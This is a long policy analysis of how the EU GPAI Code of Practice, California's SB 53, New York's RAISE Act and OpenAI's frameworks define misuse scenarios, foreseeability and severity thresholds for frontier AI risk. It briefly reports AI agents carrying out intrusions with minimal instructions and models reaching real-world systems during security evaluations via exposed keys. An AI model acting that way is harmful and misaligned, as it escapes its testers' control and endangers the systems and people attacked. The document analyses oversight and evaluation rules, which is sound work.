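The omission is more serious when the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, the company defines "appropriate" risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. It may also use other metrics, such as risk estimates, to define the tiers. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gil Gasiola, 2025) describes the test as a comparison against criteria the company itself set in advance.

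Fixing the criteria beforehand doesn't prevent a wrong result if the company leaves trained groups off the list. Suppose it sets a limit of one added expected death a year well before testing and never changes it. It then multiplies its estimate by five as a safety margin. The novice-only estimate becomes 0.5, so the model passes. If the list had included the trained groups, the estimate would have been 800 times the limit even before the safety margin.

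The margin must be "appropriate" and reflect uncertainty in the company's assessment. The glossary's definition of "assessment" includes identifying risks, so the margin should allow for risks the company failed to identify. But the margin would have to be about 8,000-fold to cover this omission, and no company would choose one that large unless it already suspected what was missing.

The list can also affect whether outsiders examine a later model. Signatories must normally have independent external evaluators test a model, but they may skip this if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, an earlier model that the Code lets them treat as safe. In that case, they also don't have to give outside evaluators free access after release or publish a summary of the model report.

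To qualify under Appendix 2.2, a model must meet three conditions. First, the signatory does not reasonably foresee any materially different risk scenario, a phrase that is itself hard to interpret. Second, the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. Third, the signatory knows of no differences that could be expected to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased.

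A company that considered only novices last time, and does so again, will easily meet the scenario condition. The benchmark condition is harder to meet, since a more capable model should score higher, but the company may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk. A small improvement that made no difference to novices might still help the trained groups a good deal, and a company that had never considered those groups could disregard it.

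In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, Torchio and Goodger (2025) saw why the exemption might cause concern, but thought external assessment might become normal anyway because companies want their new releases to be different. That seems right for flagship models. Smaller and cheaper versions are more likely to qualify for the exemption, because their developers don't usually expect them to outperform the flagship.

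### Where the Code is exact

The Code does give figures for some requirements. Every signatory must consider four mandatory risks, and must protect its model against theft by ten professionals who have a budget of up to one million euros and major infrastructure already in place for cyberattacks, but no access to the company.

The Code is also fairly exact about testing. It gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and evaluation methods. A company that skips outside evaluation because it can't find qualified evaluators must have searched for them early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days. A company's report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The suggested qualifications for testers include a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field.

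The 20-day figure shows that guidance can combine an open term with a number. It applies to "most" risks and methods, so a company with a good reason can take less time, but one that allowed three days would have to explain why. Companies have no comparable starting point when they choose scenarios.

The company must plan for ten professionals trying to steal the model, but Measure 2.2 doesn't specifically require a scenario in which the same ten people open an ordinary account and use the model to attack a power company. The Code describes a capable adversary for theft, so it could have described one for misuse as well.

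### Why scenarios have no minimum

The Code went through three drafts before the final version. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* already reported a need to balance clear commitments with the flexibility to adapt as the technology develops. For that draft, the chairs focused on clarifying the text, adding essential details and making the demands proportionate, for example to the provider's size.

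The third draft, of March 2025, moved further towards flexibility. According to LexisNexis (2025), it shifted from prescriptive rules to expected results, gave providers more choice in how to achieve the Code's safety aims, and removed key performance indicators. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* described a more streamlined structure with 16 safety and security commitments, and the final chapter has ten. Merging commitments needn't weaken them, but drafters who were cutting and simplifying were unlikely to add a detailed list of attackers.

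Torchio and Goodger found significant concessions in the process, particularly in its last few months. They noted that industry strongly opposed strict measures and that companies repeatedly said they might not sign. They also cited a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had privileged access to meetings and workshops. They listed the removal of "adequacy assessments for providers" among the most notable changes in the final text, though signatories must still assess whether their own framework is adequate at least every 12 months.

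Some experts thought the Code stretched the AI Act too far, while civil society groups thought it left providers too much leeway. The final version kept external evaluation and dropped an earlier division of risks into two classes, which opponents had criticized for making serious harms look optional. Torchio and Goodger called the result an acceptable compromise.

None of this explains Measure 2.2 specifically. Torchio and Goodger don't discuss scenarios, and the chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in their statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy without tying either to scenarios. The drafters may have left out a minimum number of scenarios partly because of lobbying, but there are also legitimate reasons to leave it out. The four mandatory risks are very different, and loss of control may involve no attacker, so a number that suited cyberattacks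 could be useless for the other risks. Companies could also meet a minimum by padding the list, as in the example above with ten extra novice scenarios.

Those reasons don't apply as well to a minimum range of attackers. The drafters could have asked signatories to consider at least one novice and one capable group for each misuse risk, or explain why they hadn't. This rule would have caught the omission in the worked example, and a company couldn't have met it by listing ten versions of the same novice. It seems more likely that the drafters left it out while simplifying the whole text than that they considered it and decided it wouldn't work.

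### What the Commission has clarified since

The chairs expected the AI Office to fill some of the gaps. In their July 2025 statement, they called for continuing guidance on how to comply as the technology changes and for regular reviews of the chapter, perhaps every two years.

The most detailed interpretation so far, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), covers another subject. Published on 28 October, it examines how to interpret Commitment 8, under which companies decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. It uses legal analysis and practice in other safety-critical industries to develop priorities and a detailed checklist for providers.

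Commitment 8 has some bearing on scenarios, because someone inside the company has to judge whether the list of scenarios is good enough. A company can satisfy Measure 8.1 in part by making an executive who doesn't also run research or product development responsible for monitoring risk. That executive has less reason to prefer a short list than the head of a product waiting for release does. But a clear division of responsibilities doesn't determine which attackers belong on the list.

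The Commission doesn't appear to have published a companion study on scenarios, risk modelling or risk acceptance. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence, so it too is mainly about who should do the work.

The AI Office has given one useful signal about risk acceptance. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reported that on 17 July 2026 the AI Office and signatories discussed "marginal-risk clauses", under which a company might change its safety approach because competitors were releasing more capable and possibly unsafe models. The AI Office stressed that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A signatory that loosened its acceptance criteria whenever a competitor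 did would now find it harder to call them "appropriate". The remark leaves open how much risk is acceptable in ordinary circumstances, which circumstances are exceptional, and which safeguards are appropriate.

Outside experts have tried to supply some of the missing detail. GovAI's October report makes nine recommendations on biological risk, including that companies link each capability threshold to a named response and report biological uplift in a standard format. It also found that evaluations had mostly focused on a model's ordinary public release and had covered other settings, such as trusted access programmes for selected users, less consistently. A list of attackers built around the public release would miss a malicious person inside an approved organisation. Some of the recommendations depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

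The Commission's study shows how an official reading of "appropriate" scenarios might proceed. It interprets the text by its ordinary meaning, the surrounding provisions and related law, and its purpose. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the EU principle that favours readings which give a rule practical effect. The ordinary meaning, "suitable and necessary", does little to clarify Measure 2.2. The surrounding provisions help more, because the elicitation minimum and the exemption from external evaluation both depend on the scenarios, and would mean little if a company could satisfy the measure with a single scenario about a novice. Under Recital (i), signatories should also interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

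On that reading, a company could justify leaving trained groups out by citing evidence that its model gives them no meaningful help, but not by pointing out that the Code never mentions them.

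## Which misuses count as "reasonably foreseeable"?

On the best reading of the EU rules, a misuse is reasonably foreseeable if a competent developer in the same position would have anticipated it, even if the actual developer did not. Neither the AI Act nor the Code states this test explicitly. It would require developers to plan for attacks that others have already documented. By late 2026, these included attacks in which the intruder delegated most of the work to an AI agent.

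### Two definitions in the AI Act

The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" appears in two definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of part of the Act. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" of an AI system as use that departs from its intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

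The "reasonably foreseeable" standard works well for a product with a narrow purpose. Suppose a company sells software that ranks hospital patients by urgency, and its instructions tell nurses to check every ranking. On a busy night some nurses will skip the check. Anyone who has worked in a hospital could predict that, so the company has to plan for it.

A general-purpose model has no comparable purpose to depart from. Under Article 3(63) it can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and other companies build it into their own products. When the hospital gang asks for a message from the payroll office, the model writes a business email, which is one of the uses its provider sells it for. Only the gang's intention makes this a misuse. If the provider declared the intended purpose to be any lawful use, every crime would depart from it, but that wouldn't help anyone decide which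 crimes to model. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) similarly argues that general-purpose models can pose threats through their underlying capabilities, whatever use the developer intended.

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk without mentioning purpose. It covers risks that have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The developer can therefore start from the harm and work back to the people who might cause it. According to Recital 110, conditions of misuse influence these risks. Because the definition includes "actual" effects, such a harm counts once it has occurred, without proof that it was foreseeable.

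To count as systemic, a foreseeable risk must also be "specific to" capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that harms such as large-scale manipulation can come from many kinds of model. A provider could admit that the gang's emails are foreseeable, then argue that the risk isn't systemic because an older, free model writes them just as well. Signatories of the Code can't use that argument as easily, because they must always assess the risk of large-scale cyberattacks.

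### Product safety and negligence

EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, lists "reasonably foreseeable misuse" among the AI Act's defined terms alongside "safety component" and "conformity assessment", both standard terms in product-safety law. The EU's 2006 Machinery Directive already used the phrase for uses that are not intended in the instructions but may result from predictable human behaviour. Manufacturers have to design for the people who will operate a machine, including tired and careless ones. The European Parliament's version of the Act, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, kept a similar reference to the instructions for use, but the final definition of misuse leaves it out.

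The older idea fits careless workers better than criminals. A worker who removes a guard from a saw isn't trying to defeat the manufacturer, but an attacker whose request is refused will rephrase it, switch accounts or split the task into harmless-looking pieces. A developer has to foresee how people will respond to its safeguards as well as how they will use the model.

Negligence law, which decides when people must pay for harm they carelessly caused, also relies on foreseeability. Courts generally ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. This test is objective because it doesn't depend on what the defendant actually anticipated. Under a subjective test, a company that gave little thought to possible harms would have fewer duties than a careful one.

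An objective test doesn't have to follow industry habits either. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case in which the court found a tugboat inadequately equipped because it had no working radio receiver, although few tugboats carried one. The court compared the price of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo.

A similar comparison can show how hard a developer ought to look for misuse. Suppose a review by outside specialists costs $100,000 and has a 1% chance of revealing an attack that would do $50 million of damage, which the company could then prevent. The expected saving is 0.01 × $50 million, or $500,000, which is five times the cost of the review. A reasonable developer would therefore commission it even if none of its competitors did.

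Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework may already carry weight in American courts, because they help show what reasonable practice is. By the same reasoning, a claimant could point to NIST's January 2025 advice on models that execute entire attack chains. American negligence law shows how an objective test works, though it doesn't govern the EU Code.

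### "Signatories do not reasonably foresee"

The exemption from outside evaluation in Appendix 2.2 of the Code applies only if "Signatories do not reasonably foresee any materially different systemic risk scenario". This wording refers to what the company foresees rather than what is foreseeable, so the test looks subjective.

Two features of the Code's wording bring it close to an objective test. The word "reasonably" would be pointless if any sincere belief were enough, and the company may reach its conclusion only after it has carried out the Code's process for identifying risks. A company that sincerely foresaw nothing, but hadn't looked, wouldn't qualify. Another condition in the same appendix refers to "known differences" between two models that "could be reasonably foreseen" to increase the risk materially. Which differences are known depends on the company's information, but any expert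 could judge what might follow from them.

Critics can still object that the phrase gives developers a reason not to look for misuses. A company that employs no security specialists and reads no incident reports will foresee very little, and outsiders will struggle to find out how hard it tried. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japanese nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that the governance system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Safety problems persisted while companies complied with formal procedures. An AI company could likewise complete every section of its risk assessment without consulting the experts most likely to find problems.

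Under an objective test, ignorance is no defence if a reasonable developer would have known about the misuse. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code sets out much of what that developer would have read. Under Measure 2.1, a signatory must take account of incidents and near misses, information about similar models, and relevant warnings from the AI Office, its scientific panel or initiatives the AI Office has endorsed. Measure 3.1 requires it to gather information that isn't tied to its own model, through methods such as web searches, reviews of incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews.

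The Code's precautionary principle goes a little further by having signatories recognise that they should extrapolate from current adoption rates and research trends when they identify risks, particularly where the data don't yet allow a complete assessment. If models complete longer stretches of an attack every few months, a developer shouldn't wait until someone has been harmed before it writes a scenario in which a model completes a whole attack.

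This reply is convincing against a company that didn't look at all, but weaker against one that looked a little, because the search's breadth and depth need only be "appropriate" to the risk and the listed methods are examples. If the company spent an afternoon on web searches, the AI Office would have to explain why a reasonable developer would have done more. A provider that hasn't signed the Code can also argue that Measures 2.1 and 3.1 don't bind it, and the AI Office would then have to rely on the wording of the Act.

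An objective test can also be unfair to developers, because almost any attack looks predictable after it happens. A fair judge has to consider only what a developer could have known at the time. Measure 7.2 helps by requiring signatories to describe, in their reports to the AI Office, the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The AI Office can then compare this dated record of what each company expected with what was public on the same date.

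### How recorded misuse changes the answer

The public record of AI-assisted hacking grew quickly in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that technical skill no longer separated low-risk actors from high-risk ones, and that "orchestration", meaning how well they directed the AI's work, mattered instead. This published finding is a reason for developers to reconsider sorting hacking scenarios only by the attacker's skill.

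Warnings came before most of the attacks. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and the UK, said AI could transform cyber operations within months. As late as September, software makers were issuing patches at a record rate, but there was no sign of a matching rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 3 November the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was still describing the danger as a future one (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

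By then somebody had already attacked the European Commission. The Commission detected the first signs on 22 October and confirmed the attack on 19 November, calling it an "AI-generated cyber campaign". *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the EU's cybersecurity team had identified the tool as ARTEX, a free hacking platform that uses AI. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. The Commission found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026), this was the first cyberattack using an AI tool that the EU had reported.

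Five days after the Commission's statement, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a model plan and carry out an intrusion in steps. Security teams had built them to test their own defences. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that attackers ran them on cheap open models or on models they accessed through illegal resellers, and that the results ranged from outages to compromised systems.

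Johnson also describes a case very similar to that of the hospital gang. An attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked a model to find a way in, without telling it which services to probe or how. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it insert commands into a database. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike presented the case to show how rudimentary the instructions were.

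After these reports, a developer of a capable model would find it very hard to argue that an attack run largely by an AI agent was unforeseeable. Because of the resellers, a company that carefully checks who opens an account should now also foresee that somebody else may be using it.

Nobody has said publicly which model ARTEX was running when it attacked the Commission, so the case doesn't show that any particular provider contributed. Neither Johnson nor Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, gives a number for the rise. Developers need numbers to estimate how likely an attack is, but a credible report is enough to put it on their list of reasonably foreseeable misuses.

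A provider could use the same reports to argue that the marginal risk from its new model is small because cheap open models can already do this. The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, although it also credited the tools with "an uplift in capability" through speed, persistence and low cost. The argument can be a good reason to give a scenario a low score, but the provider still has to write the scenario before scoring it.

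New reports also affect models already on sale. In *Recital 111* and *Recital 115* of the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lawmakers accepted that people may understand a model's capabilities better after its release, and that serious incidents may occur despite a provider's efforts to identify risks. Measure 7.6 of the Code requires signatories to update their reports when they have reasonable grounds to think their case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined, for example by a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems. A provider that reasonably left out autonomous attacks in 2025 may therefore have to add them for the same model now.

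### Secret tests and classified intelligence

Sometimes only the developer's own confidential tests reveal a misuse. Suppose company A ignores public reports of a new kind of attack, while company B discovers a different attack in its own tests and tells nobody. Whether each attack counts as "reasonably foreseeable" depends on whether the standard is the developer's knowledge or the public's.

| Test | Company A's attack | Company B's attack |
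|---|---|---|
| Subjective: did this company foresee it? | No | Yes |
| Objective, using public information only | Yes | No |
| Objective, using public information and what the company knew | Yes | Yes |

Only the last version makes sense for misuse, because company B should not be excused for a danger it discovered itself. Negligence law also generally takes a defendant's special knowledge into account. The Code has a similar effect, because signatories must consider relevant information about their own model and report to the AI Office all test results that bear on its systemic risks.

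More thorough testing can add to a company's obligations, because the company has to plan for the threats it finds. But signatories must use at least state-of-the-art tests, including open-ended ones that look for unexpected behaviour. A company that skips these tests breaks a separate commitment, and it can't then rely on not knowing what they would have shown.

Company B's competitors can't be expected to know the results of its secret tests, although they may be able to find the same attack with their own. Martin reported that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Once that was public, every developer could foresee this kind of incident. The AI Office can spread such knowledge sooner, because it receives reports from several companies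 and could warn the others in general terms without revealing trade secrets. Signatories would then have to take the warning into account.

Classified intelligence is a harder case because a developer may have no lawful way to see it. A reasonable developer can't foresee a threat from evidence that a government keeps secret, and the government is better placed to give a warning. Some of that knowledge becomes public through reports such as the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which are based on assessments that combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and open sources. A developer can act on the published judgement without seeing the evidence for it.

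Whether a threat is foreseeable also depends on how specific its description is. Only an intelligence agency might know that a certain military unit plans to attack a certain substation in March, but any developer can foresee that a state might use a model to attack a power grid. That general description is usually enough to write the scenario and test the model. Where the technical details are classified, the Code suggests proxy evaluations, which use stand-in tasks to measure similar abilities.

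A developer that learns of a threat from a classified briefing should plan for it, but national security law may forbid the developer to explain why. The Code allows signatories to redact their reports to the AI Office where such laws require it, so the AI Office may be unable to check the scenarios that worry governments most.

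## How bad must a harm be to count as "severe"?

A developer can leave even a misuse that everyone foresees out of its threat model if it judges the harm too small. California and New York set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's framework sets it at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. NIST's draft and the EU Code give no figure.

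### Words without figures

The draft from NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute is meant for models that are good at tasks posing a "serious risk" to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The institute didn't specify how many deaths or how much financial loss would make a risk serious, but its examples suggest the threshold is low. Alongside biological weapons, it lists sexual abuse images of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent. One such image can do lasting damage to one person, so a developer following the draft can't dismiss a misuse just because it wouldn't kill anyone.

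The EU Code's description of cyber risk refers to "large-scale sophisticated" attacks, which sounds like a higher bar, but only "large-scale" concerns the size of the attack. "Sophisticated" describes the attacker's methods, and a crude attack on a hospital network can kill as many people as a clever one. A developer could argue that the description excludes crude attacks, but this argument is weak because the description also includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry", which mostly lets in unskilled attackers.

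According to a recital in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, signatories who are unsure what the list of risks covers should interpret it in light of both the probability and the severity of harm. This suggests that a frequent, moderately harmful attack can matter as much as a terrible but very rare one. The recital includes no method for weighing probability against severity.

Companies have even more latitude under the commitments that leading developers made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. They promised to set thresholds at which "severe risks" from a model would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The companies choose the thresholds, and the commitments don't specify how much harm counts as severe.

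### The documents with figures

| Document | People | Damage | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion, to property, leaving out lost share value | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion, to property, leaving out lost share value | Yes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars, economic | Not stated |
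| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion, to property | Yes |

SB 53 requires developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a risk must be foreseeable and material as well as meeting the definition's numerical thresholds. The model must also "materially contribute" to the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

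An earlier version of California's law set the threshold at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes that draft as covering harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators later halved the threshold to 50 and dropped schemes and courses of conduct, so the final law is stricter about single incidents but more lenient about harm from a long campaign.

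New York's law originally used the term "critical harm", which meant 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Mondaq. On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that aligned key definitions with California's, and the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither state's law counts a fall in share value as damage to property. If hackers destroyed $600 million of equipment and the victim's shares lost $1.4 billion, only the $600 million would count, which is below the threshold in both states.

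The figures may be hard to change. California's Department of Technology must review several definitions every year, including "frontier model" but not "catastrophic risk". In New York, the office that administers the law can recommend updates to any part of it in annual reports, which start in 2028.

OpenAI has published two different thresholds for how bad a harm must be. The *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), its policy for deciding which dangerous capabilities to track, has a footnote that sets the threshold at harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's law and the EU Code. The systemic risks it covers include those of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI states that the older framework may define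 catastrophic risk differently.

OpenAI's newer wording doesn't quite match California's statute. A nerve agent that killed 30 people and seriously injured 500 would easily pass the statute's threshold but fall short of OpenAI's figure for fatalities. This probably matters little, because OpenAI introduces its figures with "including" and designed the document to meet the law's baseline requirements. But anyone relying on the company's summary of its obligations would get the wrong number.

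The higher bar may not last. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates to December 2023, because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, the company was still applying the framework to its Astra model.

### An attack that kills 200 people

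Most people would call an attack severe if it killed 200 people and did $2 billion of damage to property. Whether a developer has to plan for such an attack depends on the document and, in the two state laws, also on how the attackers used the model.

Three hypothetical attacks have the same toll. In the first, a group releases a chemical weapon after getting expert-level help from a model. In the second, hackers leave an AI agent to shut down a region's hospitals and power supply in winter on its own. In the third, hackers carry out the same shutdown by directing every step themselves, using code that the model wrote. In all three, the risk is foreseeable, the developer and model are large enough for the state laws to apply, and the model contributes materially to the harm.

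| Document | Chemical weapon | Cyberattack, agent alone | Cyberattack, people in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Below the bar | Below the bar | Below the bar |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU Code | Yes | Yes, on a fair reading | Yes, on a fair reading |
| NIST's draft | Advised | Advised | Advised |
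| Seoul commitments | Company decides | Company decides | Company decides |

The last column is surprising because two hundred people die in each version, but under SB 53 a cyberattack counts only if no human meaningfully supervised the model. If a gang watches its agent and steps in when it gets stuck, the attack falls outside the definition. Legislators may have wanted to leave ordinary crime to criminal law and concentrate on what is new about AI. But a company can't know in advance how closely its customers will watch their agents, so it makes sense to plan for both supervised and unsupervised attacks.

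"Meaningful" is also open to interpretation. The attacker who used an agent to attack an Argentine healthcare organisation picked the target and then gave the agent hardly any instructions. One lawyer could call choosing the target meaningful intervention, while another could say that a person who doesn't know which services the agent is probing isn't supervising it. The second reading seems better, and under it the definition will cover more attacks as agents need less help.

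A "yes" in the table also leaves the developer a good deal of discretion. SB 53 requires the company to publish how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the company chooses those thresholds and doesn't have to produce a threat profile of the 200-death attack. The company can't, however, argue that 200 deaths are too few to matter.

Under the Preparedness Framework, ten such attacks would kill 2,000 people and meet the threshold for deaths, but it would take about a hundred to cause "hundreds of billions" of dollars in damage.

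### How a high bar removes whole threat profiles

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a category of capability only if it finds a plausible threat model in which that capability would lead to severe harm, and only if the category meets four other criteria. OpenAI can therefore exclude a whole family of misuses before it tests anything.

In April 2025, OpenAI concluded that risks from persuasive AI didn't fit its definition of severe harm and removed them from its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would rely instead on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring how people use its models. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society but didn't think this excused OpenAI. thezvi pointed to the framework's first version, whose highest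 level was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. A model like that seems capable of contributing to severe harm.

OpenAI notes that its other safety work covers many smaller harms that fall below the bar. The bar determines which categories the company tracks, while the safeguards within a category depend on what the model can do. OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity, for example, includes automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and a model at that level needs safeguards against misuse before release. "Critical" is also a level of capability rather than an amount of harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) named Astra as the company's first model at that level because, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

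The hospital gang therefore gets some attention even if its attack would kill only three people, because breaking into a hospital takes many of the same abilities as breaking into a power company. Safeguards that stop one will often hinder the other. But a small-time swindler who talks pensioners out of their savings needs a persuasive model rather than one that finds software flaws, and OpenAI has no tracked category for persuasion. A high bar for severity leaves the largest gaps in coverage where a small harm doesn't share a capability with a large one.

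### One incident or many

If criminals used a model to steal $2,000 from each of a million people, they would take $2 billion in total, twice the figure in SB 53, but no single theft would come near that figure. Similarly, a hundred ransomware attacks that each killed three people and did $20 million of damage would together kill 300 people and cost $2 billion. That is worse than the attack in the worked example, but none of the hundred attacks would be a catastrophe under the California or New York definition.

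The earlier California draft might have covered both, since a fraud ring's year of work is plausibly a "scheme, or course of conduct". The final law doesn't define "incident" on its own, which leaves some room for argument. Malicious software that spread through a hundred hospitals in one night would probably count as a single incident, but attacks on two hospitals a week for a year almost certainly wouldn't.

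OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no such limit in its definition of severe harm, but another of its five tests can have a similar effect. The harm must be felt as soon as it occurs, or be inevitable because no remedy is feasible. Losses that build up over a year give people time to respond, so they tend to fail that test. OpenAI is inconsistent here, though sensibly, because its listed cybersecurity dangers include a greater volume of existing attacks, which is a concern about total harm.

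NIST's calculation for cyber misuse starts from the total existing harm, so small attacks count towards it. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also allows harms to be added up, since it concerns effects on the public or society as a whole and isn't limited to one event. A provider could still object that fraud isn't specific to the most advanced models.

Adding up individual harms can miss what Hacker and colleagues call collective harm, in which an institution stops working. They draw on finance, where regulators worry less about one bank's losses than about one failure setting off others. A hundred hospital attacks spread over ten years would be a hundred local emergencies. If they all came in one month, ambulances would have nowhere to divert patients, and people might die in hospitals that nobody had attacked. Hacker and colleagues would also consider whether the harm is reversible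 and how easily it spreads, and they find the AI Act's approach too narrow. But their criteria are harder to quantify than a death toll and would leave developers a lot of discretion.

### Marginal risk as a second filter

Even if a harm is severe enough, a company may leave it out of its threat modelling because its AI model adds too little to the danger. Suppose a group attempts the 200-death attack once a year, and the model raises its chance of success from 1% to 1.5%. The model then adds one expected death a year (0.5% × 200), and the company might reasonably decide to spend its time on other scenarios.

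The result depends on the baseline, meaning the world without the model. Suppose ten successive models each add half a percentage point to the chance of success, raising it from 1% to 6%. Each model adds one expected death a year compared with its predecessor, and a company could dismiss all ten increases. If the baseline is instead the tools that existed before the first model, the tenth model is part of a five-point rise, or ten expected deaths a year.

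NIST limits its draft to the "additional or novel" risk that a model introduces, and the baseline for measuring that risk moves every time someone releases a better free model. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to decide what to track. An outcome passes its "net new" test if it was impossible with existing tools (for example, those available in 2021) and no frontier AI, or if it was impossible at that scale, for that actor or at that cost. The hospital gang's hundred tailored emails might qualify on cost alone.

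SB 53 has a narrower exclusion. It excludes risk from information that a model outputs if the information is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook as that source, but not a rival's chatbot. The exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't help a developer whose model carries out an attack itself, although the developer could still dispute whether the model contributed materially to the harm.

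OpenAI also uses a moving baseline later in its process, when it decides how strong its safeguards must be. If a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the competitor has done so and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions are stricter than a marginal-risk test alone, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the most important one, the limit on overall risk. If several companies reasoned this way, each could correctly say that it had added little risk while the total kept rising.

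### Where to set the bar

OpenAI justifies its high bar by arguing that the worst risks should get attention in proportion to their size. There is a good case for this, because experts who understand both pathogens and AI are scarce, and a company that spread them across every possible crime would do shallow work on all of them. Society can also learn from small harms in a way that it can't from a pandemic. Banks, for example, adjust to a new kind of fraud after the first few thousand cases.

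Setting the bar for severity too low also risks false alarms. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development of a model that reaches a Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. If the ability to help with a $50,000 fraud triggered the same response, the company would either stop work permanently or start ignoring the threshold. Low bars tend to produce safeguards that refuse legitimate requests, such as those from security researchers.

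One argument against setting the bar at thousands of deaths is that it can exclude attacks that add more expected deaths than the ones it keeps. Suppose a model makes a 200-death attack 10 percentage points more likely each year, and a 5,000-death attack 0.1 points more likely. The smaller attack adds 20 expected deaths a year and the larger one adds 5, but only the larger one meets the bar. If the larger attack were instead an engineered pandemic that would kill 10 million people, the same 0.1 points would add 10,000 expected deaths a year, and concentrating on the worst case would clearly be right.

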